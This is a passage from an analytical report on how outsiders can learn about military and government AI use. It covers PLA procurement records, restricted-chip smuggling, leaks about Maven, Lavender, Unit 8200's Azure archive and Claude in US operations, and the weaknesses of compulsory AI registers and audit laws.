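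Some PLA units also asked for American chips by name, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s, which the United States does not allow China to buy. It wanted them to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. McFaul and Bresnick accept that they cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses, and many of the notices they read required Chinese technology.

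Other researchers have found the same demand. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* reports that the business intelligence company WireScreen and The New York Times searched 3,800 procurement records. They found some 500 cases between 2019 and 2025 in which military units had tried to get Nvidia chips.

### Following restricted chips through universities and ports

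Restricted chips also enter China through universities. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that the chips were often a small part of a large order of many products, which made them harder for American regulators to notice. In one purchase, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four Nvidia A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

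Trade records can reveal part of the route that restricted chips take. C4ADS (2024), an investigation with The New York Times, identified a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan. The same company had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. The pattern was suspicious, but the records did not prove that these were the same machines. C4ADS (2026) has since identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

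These numbers are proof that the routes exist but weak evidence of how many chips use them. Fifty-six chips is tiny beside the roughly 113,000 Huawei chips that Epoch AI estimates are running at Horinger. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the traffic, because it counted only chips that documents named explicitly. C4ADS also points to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. That is a reason to investigate Megaspeed, but it does not show where its chips went.

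### What the records leave out

Secret purchases are the most obvious gap. About a quarter of the records from 2020 were marked confidential or secret, and outsiders could learn little from them. Secrecy was much more common early in the buying process. In the study, 52% of statements of requirements were confidential or secret, compared with 30% of invitations to bid and 13% of competitive contract awards. An analyst who reads only public documents will therefore miss many of the army's needs when it first expresses them. Purchases too sensitive to announce at all would not appear even in these percentages.

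Sometimes the buyer hides only its name. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* treats a concealed name in official procurement data as a sign that the buyer is a sensitive, state-controlled organisation. This inference is reasonable but does not identify the organisation, so an analyst cannot match the purchase to a mission.

The public records also overrepresent small experiments, so someone who relied on them alone would conclude that the PLA tries many inexpensive tools and builds nothing large. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the budgets were small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to finish. The awards with listed prices total $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spent several hundred billion dollars in each of those years.

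A request also does not show that anything was delivered. Probasco and colleagues do not know whether any of the proposals produced something that worked. In its fact sheet, C4ADS lists two A800 chips and ten gaming cards for Shanghai Maritime University as an example of procurement, but notes that the university had not yet awarded the contract. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records and could not establish whether all the products in them existed, or whether the PLA had bought its Nvidia chips before the American restrictions began. An award notice is better evidence than a request because it shows that the buyer chose a supplier, but it does not show that the supplier delivered or that anyone used the product.

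The ratio of 2,857 awards to 9,000 requests, about a third, is not a reliable measure of how many requests succeeded. The requests include early statements of intent as well as formal tenders, so one project may appear more than once. The award notices omit a set of contracts from January to April 2023 and all secret awards.

Keyword searches can make the army look more interested in AI than it is. In 2020, about a third of the initial matches were false positives, even with only 14 search terms. The later lists contain words as general as "data", "software" and "server". CSET's definition also includes purchases that "may" involve AI, along with ordinary data collection. Probasco and colleagues admit that they counted doubtful cases as AI-related. In requests about space, for instance, "algorithm" might refer to AI or just to calculating orbits, and the Chinese term for "target detection"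 can also mean recognising any object in a picture.

Different searches produce very different results. *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), by Datenna, a company that sells data on China, reports that a search for two words, roughly "smart" and "intelligence", flagged 1,617 tenders in a collection of more than 850,000 records. That is about 0.2%, a tenth of the share CSET found in 2020. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the collections contain different kinds of records, but neither measures how much of the PLA's buying is really AI.

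This makes trends hard to interpret. CSET counted 343 AI-related awards in eight months of 2020 and 1,249 in the last eight months of 2024, but much of that increase could come from the longer keyword lists and broader definition. A fairer comparison, using the same method for both years, shows awards from May to December rising from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16% increase, though their figures give 20%. Even this rise may reflect the PLA publishing more of its purchases rather than buying more AI.

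Finally, the documents can disappear. Probasco and colleagues say the requests they studied are no longer online. For that reason, and because the requests are sensitive, they do not cite individual documents and ask readers with questions to contact them. Readers of this 2026 study therefore have to trust CSET's selection and translations. Anyone could check CSET's 2020 study, because CSET later published its raw contract data on GitHub.

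Nobody has shown that foreign research caused the removal, and a purchasing website might just clear out old notices. Either way, a researcher who started collecting today would find fewer notices from 2023 than were originally posted, and might mistake the difference for growth. Researchers can guard against this only by saving documents as they appear. McFaul and Bresnick refer to hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, so the PLA has not stopped publishing.

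### What doctrine and military journals add

Purchasing records show what particular units want, but rarely why the army as a whole wants it. Doctrine, the official teaching on how to fight, helps explain why. Chinese doctrine divides modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanisation gives troops modern vehicles and weapons, informatisation connects them through networks, and "intelligentisation" adds AI and other new technologies. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* notes that President Xi Jinping called for faster intelligentisation in a 2017 speech to the Communist Party congress. The idea had already appeared in the government's 2015 defence white paper, five years before the purchases in CSET's first study.

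How much a text proves depends on who wrote or approved it. Xi's speech and the white papers set goals for the whole army. The *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defence University, shows what the army teaches its senior officers. An article by a serving officer may show only what that officer thinks, or wants others to think. Fedasiuk and colleagues quote two logistics officers who argued that big data and cloud computing would make large stockpiles unnecessary. The PLA was ordering software to manage supplies, but that does not mean it had decided to do without stockpiles.

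Less official writing is often more useful for learning about weaknesses, which governments seldom advertise. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in which defence experts discuss technological obstacles to using AI in war. Their worries don't prove failure, since an engineer who wants a bigger research budget has a reason to emphasise problems. Authors in Chinese military journals are also not free to publish everything. Still, the articles are a useful check against treating a long list of procurement requests as evidence of strength.

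A procurement request may be a sign of weakness, because armies ask for what they lack. Chinese scholars often write that military networks are hard to protect, and PLA units have asked for AI to find intruders and hidden entry points in their networks. Fedasiuk and colleagues report that the PLA has struggled to get some of the data it needs to recognise targets by radar, partly because it has little experience of war. Contracts for target recognition software would not by themselves supply that data.

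Officers' published views can also differ from laboratories' work. Some PLA officers have expressed serious reservations about weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, but laboratories with military links are working on AI for target recognition and fire control, which such weapons could use. The officers' articles are good evidence of a debate inside the PLA, but poor evidence that the doubters are winning.

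### Two views of decision support

Software that helps commanders make decisions is a good test case for comparing procurement records with doctrine, because it appears in both. China's 2017 national AI plan calls for AI to provide "strong support to command and decision-making". PLA leaders also want such software because they doubt their own officers' judgement and hope that it can compensate. An analyst who read only doctrine would expect decision support to be among the PLA's main priorities, but would know little about what the software was supposed to do.

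The requests from 2023 and 2024 give that detail. One unit wanted to predict "the future direction" of certain kinds of events by sorting through their times, places and circumstances. Others wanted software to set military objectives, allocate resources or match intelligence from several sources to the location of a target. The awards included a contract for an "Auxiliary Decision-Support System", won by iFlytek Digital, a company with close ties to the speech recognition firm iFlytek.

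In the 2020 contracts, however, command and control was one of the smaller categories, well behind vehicles and surveillance. The PLA may have bought its most important command systems in secret, or it may not yet have found a way to turn its ambition into products. The public records fit either explanation. Together, doctrine and procurement leave little doubt that the PLA wants decision support and is paying for at least some of it, but they don't show that a commander has relied on it.

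### Is the United States more open?

The US military also advertises for AI. In April 2025, the Navy published a notice for a "Virtual Agent for Data Fusion and Understanding" under a programme for small businesses. Probasco and colleagues cite it as a parallel to the PLA's requests for software that combines sensor data to track ships. The notice shows that such public requests are not unique to China, although one notice is not enough to tell which country publishes more. Both armed forces want ideas from companies outside the traditional arms industry and have to explain what they need.

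China has not published a detailed breakdown of its military spending since 2017, and its official total leaves out several major categories. Analysts of US spending can start from published budgets for research and procurement. Fedasiuk and colleagues cite estimates that the Department of Defense spent between $800 million and $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Even the US estimates depend heavily on what counts as AI. The department's own definition was broad enough to include autopilots that had been in service for decades.

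Nor does a more open budget reveal every use. It took a leak to reveal Claude's part in the Venezuela raid.

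## The case for leaks, whistleblowers and investigative reporting

Often only the people who use an AI system know what they use it for, and even the company that built it may be unable to find out. Anthropic supplies the US military with Claude Gov, a version of its model, under a contract that forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit over the government's ban on Anthropic's products, the company has no technical means of enforcing these limits and no direct view of what the military does with the model. The software records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them. Stan reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said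 he did not know what role Claude had played in a strike that killed 120 children at an Iranian school.

If the seller cannot see how a system is used, an outsider who counts chips or reads tenders is unlikely to find out. The description has to come from an insider, such as an officer who worked with the system, an engineer who set it up or an official with a grievance.

### Google and Project Maven, 2018

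In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. The project was public, and one of its chiefs told a technology conference that summer that he needed commercial partners, but the department would not name them. In early 2018, word that Google was one of them spread on an internal company mailing list, and people who knew about the argument that followed spoke to reporters anonymously. Conger and Cameron broke the story on 6 March in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*.

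*Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018) reports that Google confirmed its involvement the same day. Google described the work as a pilot project on unclassified images, for "non-offensive uses only", in which people reviewed whatever the software flagged. The Pentagon still declined to say whether Google was the only company involved.

Eric Schmidt, who until the month before had been executive chairman of Google's parent company, chaired a Pentagon advisory board whose public minutes had already recorded an "advisory role" on Maven. An analyst could have guessed from this that Google was involved, but could not have ruled out Amazon or Microsoft.

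### Israel's Lavender system, 2024

Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham about Lavender, an AI system that listed men in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham published their accounts on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024), which drew on the same interviews, reports that four of the officers put the list at 37,000 names at one stage early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target.

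The officers also said that the army had checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90% of them accurate. Satellite pictures and contracts could not have revealed this accuracy rate. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were wrongly on it.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) replied that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides therefore accept that Lavender exists and holds information on suspected militants, but they disagree about whether it is AI and how much analysts relied on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

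### Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025

In May 2025, Microsoft reported that it had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm, but acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

On 6 August, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The review had missed this. The unit's commander had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and by early 2022 engineers from both organisations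 were designing the separate area. The reporters had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained leaked Microsoft documents. Three of the intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes.

Microsoft said it had not known about any surveillance of civilians, and began a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company's own records supported "elements" of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had switched some of these services off. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not look up without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft's records are hard to reconcile with an IDF spokesperson's earlier statement that the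 company "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data.

Here too there was an earlier sign of intent. The unit's commander wrote in a 2021 book that intelligence agencies needed to "migrate to the cloud", but he did not say which cloud they would use or whose phone calls it would store.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran, 2026

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. On 13 February The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the forces had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with the data analysis company Palantir. Reuters relayed the story in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation itself, not just in preparing for it.

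Official statements have since made the report more credible without adding much detail. In March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir after the raid whether its AI had been used, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic denies discussing specific operations with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. In September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld one of the bans on Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court mentioned a dispute over the use of Claude in "an ongoing overseas military operation" but did not identify the operation. Claude's role in Venezuela is still undisclosed, as Martinez notes in *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (2026).

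News of the next use came much faster. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Within days the Journal reported that US forces had used Claude to analyse intelligence, identify potential targets and simulate combat (relayed in Goreja, 2026). By 5 March US Central Command had confirmed that it was using a range of AI tools, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). RTÉ reported that its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the tools could cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. This suggests that a military will sometimes announce its own use of AI, at least when the announcement makes it look formidable.

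### How long each use stayed hidden

| Use | Began | Became public | Detection lag | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, with Google's help | December 2017 | 6 March 2018 | 2 to 3 months | Google confirmed its role the same day |
| Lavender in the Gaza war | October 2023 | 3 April 2024 | About 6 months | IDF admitted a database but denied that it was AI |
| Unit 8200's archive on Azure | 2022 | 6 August 2025 | 2.6 to 3.6 years | Microsoft confirmed parts after 50 days |
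| Claude in the Venezuela raid | 3 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 41 days | Anthropic declined to comment |
| Claude in the Iran strikes | 28 February 2026 | Within days | Days | Central Command confirmed AI tools in general |

The starting dates are the weakest part of the table. Maven was reportedly used against the Islamic State from December 2017, but that does not prove Google's pilot was already part of it. Engadget's *Israel is reportedly storing millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers* dates the surveillance effort to 2022 without giving a month. For Claude, the lag depends on what counts as the event. According to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, though the details of those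 earlier operations may never become public.

The table also makes leaks look faster than they are, because it can't include uses that are still secret. As a hypothetical example, suppose that half of all secret uses come out after six months and half after four years. Someone who studied only the uses that began in the past two years would find a lag of six months every time. The lags for the 2026 cases are short partly because any use from that year that will stay hidden until 2030 is missing from the table.

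### Why some uses leak and others do not

Each additional person who knows a secret is another who might reveal it. If each of n people has the same independent chance q of talking to a reporter in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is:

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1% (another invented figure), a project known to 50 people has about a 5% chance of leaking in a year, and one known to 1,000 has a 63% chance. In reality, people do not decide independently. At Google, hundreds or thousands of employees could read the same angry messages in the same week. A small team that believes in its work may say nothing for years.

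Moral objections clearly lead some insiders to speak out. One of the Lavender officers said that the army's permissive policy on casualties had "an element of revenge". At Microsoft's annual conference in May 2025, an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech to accuse the company of killing Palestinians. Insiders also have practical complaints. Some members of Unit 8200 disliked keeping sensitive material abroad, and one source said that Azure cost significantly more than buying servers would have. Another Lavender officer spoke to the reporter despite defending the use of AI on low-ranking targets.

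Leaks, whistleblowers and investigative reporting seldom reveal uses of AI that upset nobody. According to Martinez, the Anthropic litigation revealed that US agencies had used Claude to summarise threat assessments and translate intercepted messages. No employee was likely to risk a career to expose that, but the two parties had to describe their relationship in court.

A dispute between parties who share a secret can also expose it. The reports about Venezuela appeared while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an anonymous senior official described Anthropic's alleged question to Palantir and added that "everything's on the table", including ending the partnership. The official would have had less reason to mention the raid if the two sides had been on good terms.

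Finally, someone has to be able to publish the story. All five uses in the table involve the American or Israeli military. A Chinese officer who described a targeting system to a reporter would risk a long prison sentence, and no newspaper in mainland China could safely print the account. Ranking countries by leaked uses would therefore put the United States and Israel far ahead of China, even if the Chinese military used AI just as much.

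Leaks and press reports also overrepresent large companies, which have more staff who might talk and names that attract readers. When the Pentagon refused to list Maven's contractors, the public knew about Google's role but not any smaller company's. Axios could not tell whether US forces had used models other than Claude in Venezuela. The lack of reports about other models is weak evidence that they were not used, because their makers were not in a public dispute with the Pentagon.

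### How far to trust a leak

The number of newspapers that carry a story is a poor measure of how well supported it is. The Guardian and +972 Magazine both relied on the same six anonymous officers for their reports on Lavender, and Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's story and adds no new evidence that US forces used Claude. Axios had two sources of its own, which is stronger evidence, though they could have been the same people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

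It matters more whether the sources belong to different organisations and want different things. The Unit 8200 investigation is the best supported of these cases because people from both Microsoft and Israeli intelligence described the same project, and the leaked documents contained details that others could check, such as the 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data held on servers in the Netherlands. Microsoft searched its business records and found Israeli use of storage there. Its admission is strong evidence because the company had good reason to prefer a different answer.

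Even so, Microsoft confirmed less than the reporters had claimed. Its reviewers never opened the customer's files, so the claim that the archive contained phone calls still depends on the reporters' sources and documents. The reporters could not tell how much of the 11,500 terabytes belonged to Unit 8200. It is also unclear why the first review failed. The Guardian reported concerns that Microsoft staff in Israel had concealed key details from executives, which would mean that some of the people the company asked knew the answers but withheld them.

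A source with a grudge may truthfully report that a system was used but mislead about the circumstances. Pentagon officials presented Anthropic's question about the raid as a sign that the company might try to obstruct operations. Amodei denied that the company had raised any such concern, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Official accounts may also conflict about when Anthropic asked. Michael said it was after the raid, while the appeals court wrote of an operation that was still under way. If both meant Venezuela, one of them has the timing wrong, and the timing affects how threatening the question was. None of this casts much doubt on the claim that US forces used Claude, which neither side has denied.

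Leaked documents can be forged. In 2004 CBS News broadcast memos about President George W. Bush's military service, then admitted within two weeks that it could not prove they were genuine. Its source had supplied only copies. A government that wanted to exaggerate its AI, or to embarrass a rival, could plant convincing forgeries. Reporters guard against this by tracing where a document came from, asking people who should have seen it at the time, and putting specific claims to the accused organisation before they publish. A specific question is harder to dismiss than a general one, and even a hostile answer can help. In trying to rebut the Lavender story, the IDF confirmed that there was a database.

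### Do leaks come too late to warn anyone?

The objection is right about short operations. Nobody could have used the Journal's February report to influence a raid that had ended in January. But many uses of AI last much longer, and a leak can still change them. After about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Maven, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following March, according to Best Practice AI, which cites CNN. Microsoft cut off some of the Israeli defence ministry's services seven weeks after the Unit 8200 story. This ended Microsoft's part in the work those services had supported, but it did not stop the surveillance, because the unit could move its recordings elsewhere.

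Late leaks also help observers judge other kinds of evidence. Microsoft's finding of "no evidence" seemed a reason to doubt the accusations against it until August 2025, but now seems to show how little a supplier can learn by questioning its own staff. An auditor who receives a similar assurance from another cloud company should give it less weight, especially if the customer is an intelligence agency.

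Part of the delay comes from going through the press, since a reporter has to find sources, win their trust and check what they say. Under a treaty, informants might be able to report much faster if they could safely go straight to an inspector.

### Who protects the informant

US law protects some AI staff, but mainly when they report to officials. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report lawbreaking or serious dangers to Congress or an inspector general. Neither law would protect someone who gave a newspaper classified details of a military operation. In May 2025, Senator Chuck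 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to cover AI staff nationwide.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further in one respect, because it can protect people who go public, for instance if the authorities fail to act on a report or the danger is imminent. Since August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive does not override the rules on classified information. The law is therefore weakest on military and security uses, which are where leaks have so far revealed the most. It would not have protected people who leaked information about Lavender or the Venezuela raid, even if both had been European.

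An international agreement could give whistleblowers a safer way to report. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes that would keep reports confidential and cover only narrowly defined violations. The narrow scope is meant to reassure governments that their staff won't hand over unrelated secrets. Such programmes need no new technology, so states could start them soon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat made a more ambitious proposal for nuclear disarmament, under which every member state would pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international body.

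A law of that kind does little good if the government that passed it is the one breaking the treaty. Israel imprisoned the nuclear technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he described its weapons programme to a British newspaper, and a more repressive state could do worse, including to an informant's family. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, but they consider it unclear how well these programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A state that planned to cheat could involve fewer people and choose them carefully. Under the earlier formula, 100 people who are each a tenth as likely to talk as the original staff have only about a 1% chance of exposing the project in a year.

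## The case for compulsory registers and incident reports

Unlike leaks, a legal duty to report covers dull systems as well as shocking ones. It also requires information from the only party that can easily provide it. Epoch AI has to estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, but the owner could read the figure off a meter and explain what the machines were doing.

A duty to report AI systems is useful even when the owner lies. Today, a company that doesn't disclose an AI system has usually broken no law. If registration were compulsory, leaving the system out would be a breach, and anyone who later found a contract or a leaked email could prove it. The journalists who discovered live face-recognition alerts in New Orleans could show that the police had broken the rules, because the law required the police to report their face searches.

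### The US federal inventory

A presidential order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The 2025 list has 3,611 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them.

Even the growth of the list is uncertain. Global Government Forum puts it at 105%, starting from 1,757 entries for 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, which implies about 2,130 entries for 2024, so Global Government Forum probably used an early count. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, though its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency's actual use had not changed much. Without NASA,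 the 69% growth falls to about 51%.

Inventory entries also represent different amounts of use. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses, such as drafting documents or writing code, once for the whole organisation. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said more than three quarters of the major agencies had given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Such a chatbot may take up one line of the inventory, the same as a trial with six users.

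The largest gaps are deliberate. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file, and other agencies can leave out AI that is part of a national security system. Neither Project Maven nor the use of Claude in Venezuela would have appeared on the lists. Most basic and applied research is exempt too. Agencies also file only once a year, and OMB counts a use as "retired" only if it was on the previous year's list, so a system that an agency adopts in February and drops in October seems to fit none of OMB's categories.

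Agencies also decide which of their own systems are risky. OMB requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the principal basis for an important decision. Brookings matched entries from 2024 and 2025 and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the riskier class, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of the changes may be justified, since the Trump administration had narrowed the definition. But FedScoop reports that several agencies edited their lists around April 2026, when the safeguards became compulsory, and that some removed the high-impact label. More than 85% of the deployed systems that kept the label lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

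### What auditors found behind the lists

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) list of AI uses with what the tax agency was actually doing. In June 2025, the IRS had 126 active uses on its internal list. It had marked 65 of them as sensitive or as exempt research, so the public could expect to see at most 61.

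The internal list was incomplete as well. It omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometrics, and several tools that helped criminal investigators gather information online to build cases. Contractors supplied these tools too, and some officials had not understood that the rules covered them. GAO found at least one defect in 62 of the listed entries. Over a quarter of all entries did not state what benefit the IRS expected, and nearly a tenth did not state whether the system was active or what stage it had reached.

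Entries could also arrive late. In November 2022 the IRS began work on a system to spot possible insider threats among employees and other users, but the system did not appear on the internal list until June 2025, 31 months later. That is about as long as the lowest estimate of the lag for Unit 8200's archive on Azure. The IRS had a team that checked entries for quality, but it suspended the checks in early 2025 after losing staff.

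Some agencies filed nothing. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, in March 2026, had seven entries, and officials said none was close to full implementation. Yet the agency was using AI during the years it published no inventory. It had used machine learning against loan fraud since at least 2021, and FedScoop reports that it had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024.

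Registers also list systems that are not AI. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) reports GAO's finding that one of the two cybersecurity uses listed by the Department of Homeland Security was not AI. Such errors were common in the early years. After an earlier review of 23 agencies, GAO recommended that 15 of them correct or complete their inventories.

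The inventory is still useful. GAO could identify the missing IRS tools as omissions only because there was a list that should have included them. GAO's findings don't give a rate of omission, though, because the auditors looked where they suspected gaps instead of checking a random sample of offices.

### Britain ties the register to the budget

The British government has published records of its algorithms since 2022 and made them compulsory for departments in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly, once they reach the pilot stage. No statute requires the records. But a team must promise to publish a record before it receives money for such a tool, as the minister Ian Murray explained in a written answer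 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

This is a clever way to enforce a register because it catches a system before anyone has a reason to hide it. But it would miss a tool that a department gets for free, as the New Orleans police did.

The UK government aimed to publish records for all the qualifying tools it had identified in its main departments by the end of 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that it met this deadline and gives a total of 125 records. This total does not show how many AI systems the government has, because the register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, includes a mortgage repayment calculator as well as software that matches faces when people on probation check in by video. Murray told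 Parliament that nobody centrally counts every AI tool in operation. The American list is 29 times as long, but much of the difference must come from the rules, since Britain does not require records for tools still in development or for most office software.

Unlike the Pentagon, Britain's Ministry of Defence has to take part in its government's register. Bodies that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover are exempt, including the intelligence agencies. A department also publishes no record of a tool if it would refuse to confirm or deny that the tool exists, so readers cannot tell whether the department has no such tool or is concealing one.

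### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools each year for racial and gender bias. Employers must post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students, acting as job seekers, looked for these documents from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

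Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had to comply, so this does not establish a compliance rate of 5%. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if its score is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion. Two employers could use identical software and only one would be covered, depending on how much weight their recruiters gave the score, and employers judge this themselves.

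An employer without a visible audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might never have heard of the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have done the audit and kept the results private. It might also have notified applicants by email, which is legal, or posted the documents where the students didn't find them. Only some of these are breaches, and the students had no power to inspect the companies. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an investigator can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law.

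The 18 audits the students saw don't establish the compliance rate without a count of the employers that used tools covered by the law. Compliance would be 90% if 20 of the employers used such tools, but only 9% if 200 did.

The published audits are probably skewed towards good results too. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50% of men and 40% of women pass a screening, the ratio for women is 0.8, the level below which US regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. Nearly all the audits the students found had ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided not to post them. The law doesn't ban biased tools, but publishing a bad audit could help an applicant sue under other laws.

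Enforcement did little to resolve the doubt. The New York State Comptroller audited the city department responsible. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that city staff reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. If all 17 were real and included the city's one, the city detected at most 6% of the problems, even though these employers had published something. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reports that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

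The city relied on complaints to find violators. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints, but the comptroller's auditors later made test calls to the city's hotline and found that 75% never reached the department, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city also still lacks a complete inventory of its own systems and relies on its agencies to report what they use.

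A law requiring every employer above a certain size to file a form, even if it has nothing to declare, would remove much of the ambiguity. OMB already has this rule for federal agencies. An agency that uses no AI must notify OMB and post a statement on its website. An inspector can then prove that a false "no" is a breach, but cannot prove one from a blank web page.

### News databases and legal duties to report incidents

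Most public knowledge of AI failures comes from volunteers and the press. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors check them, usually against news stories. An OECD monitor gathers incidents from the news automatically. These collections are free and quick, and they don't need any government's permission. But they can include only what a journalist or a victim noticed, so they are likely to miss a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own network, where it has no victim to report it.

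Legal duties are meant to cover those cases. The main ones are in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model.

| Duty | What must be reported | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
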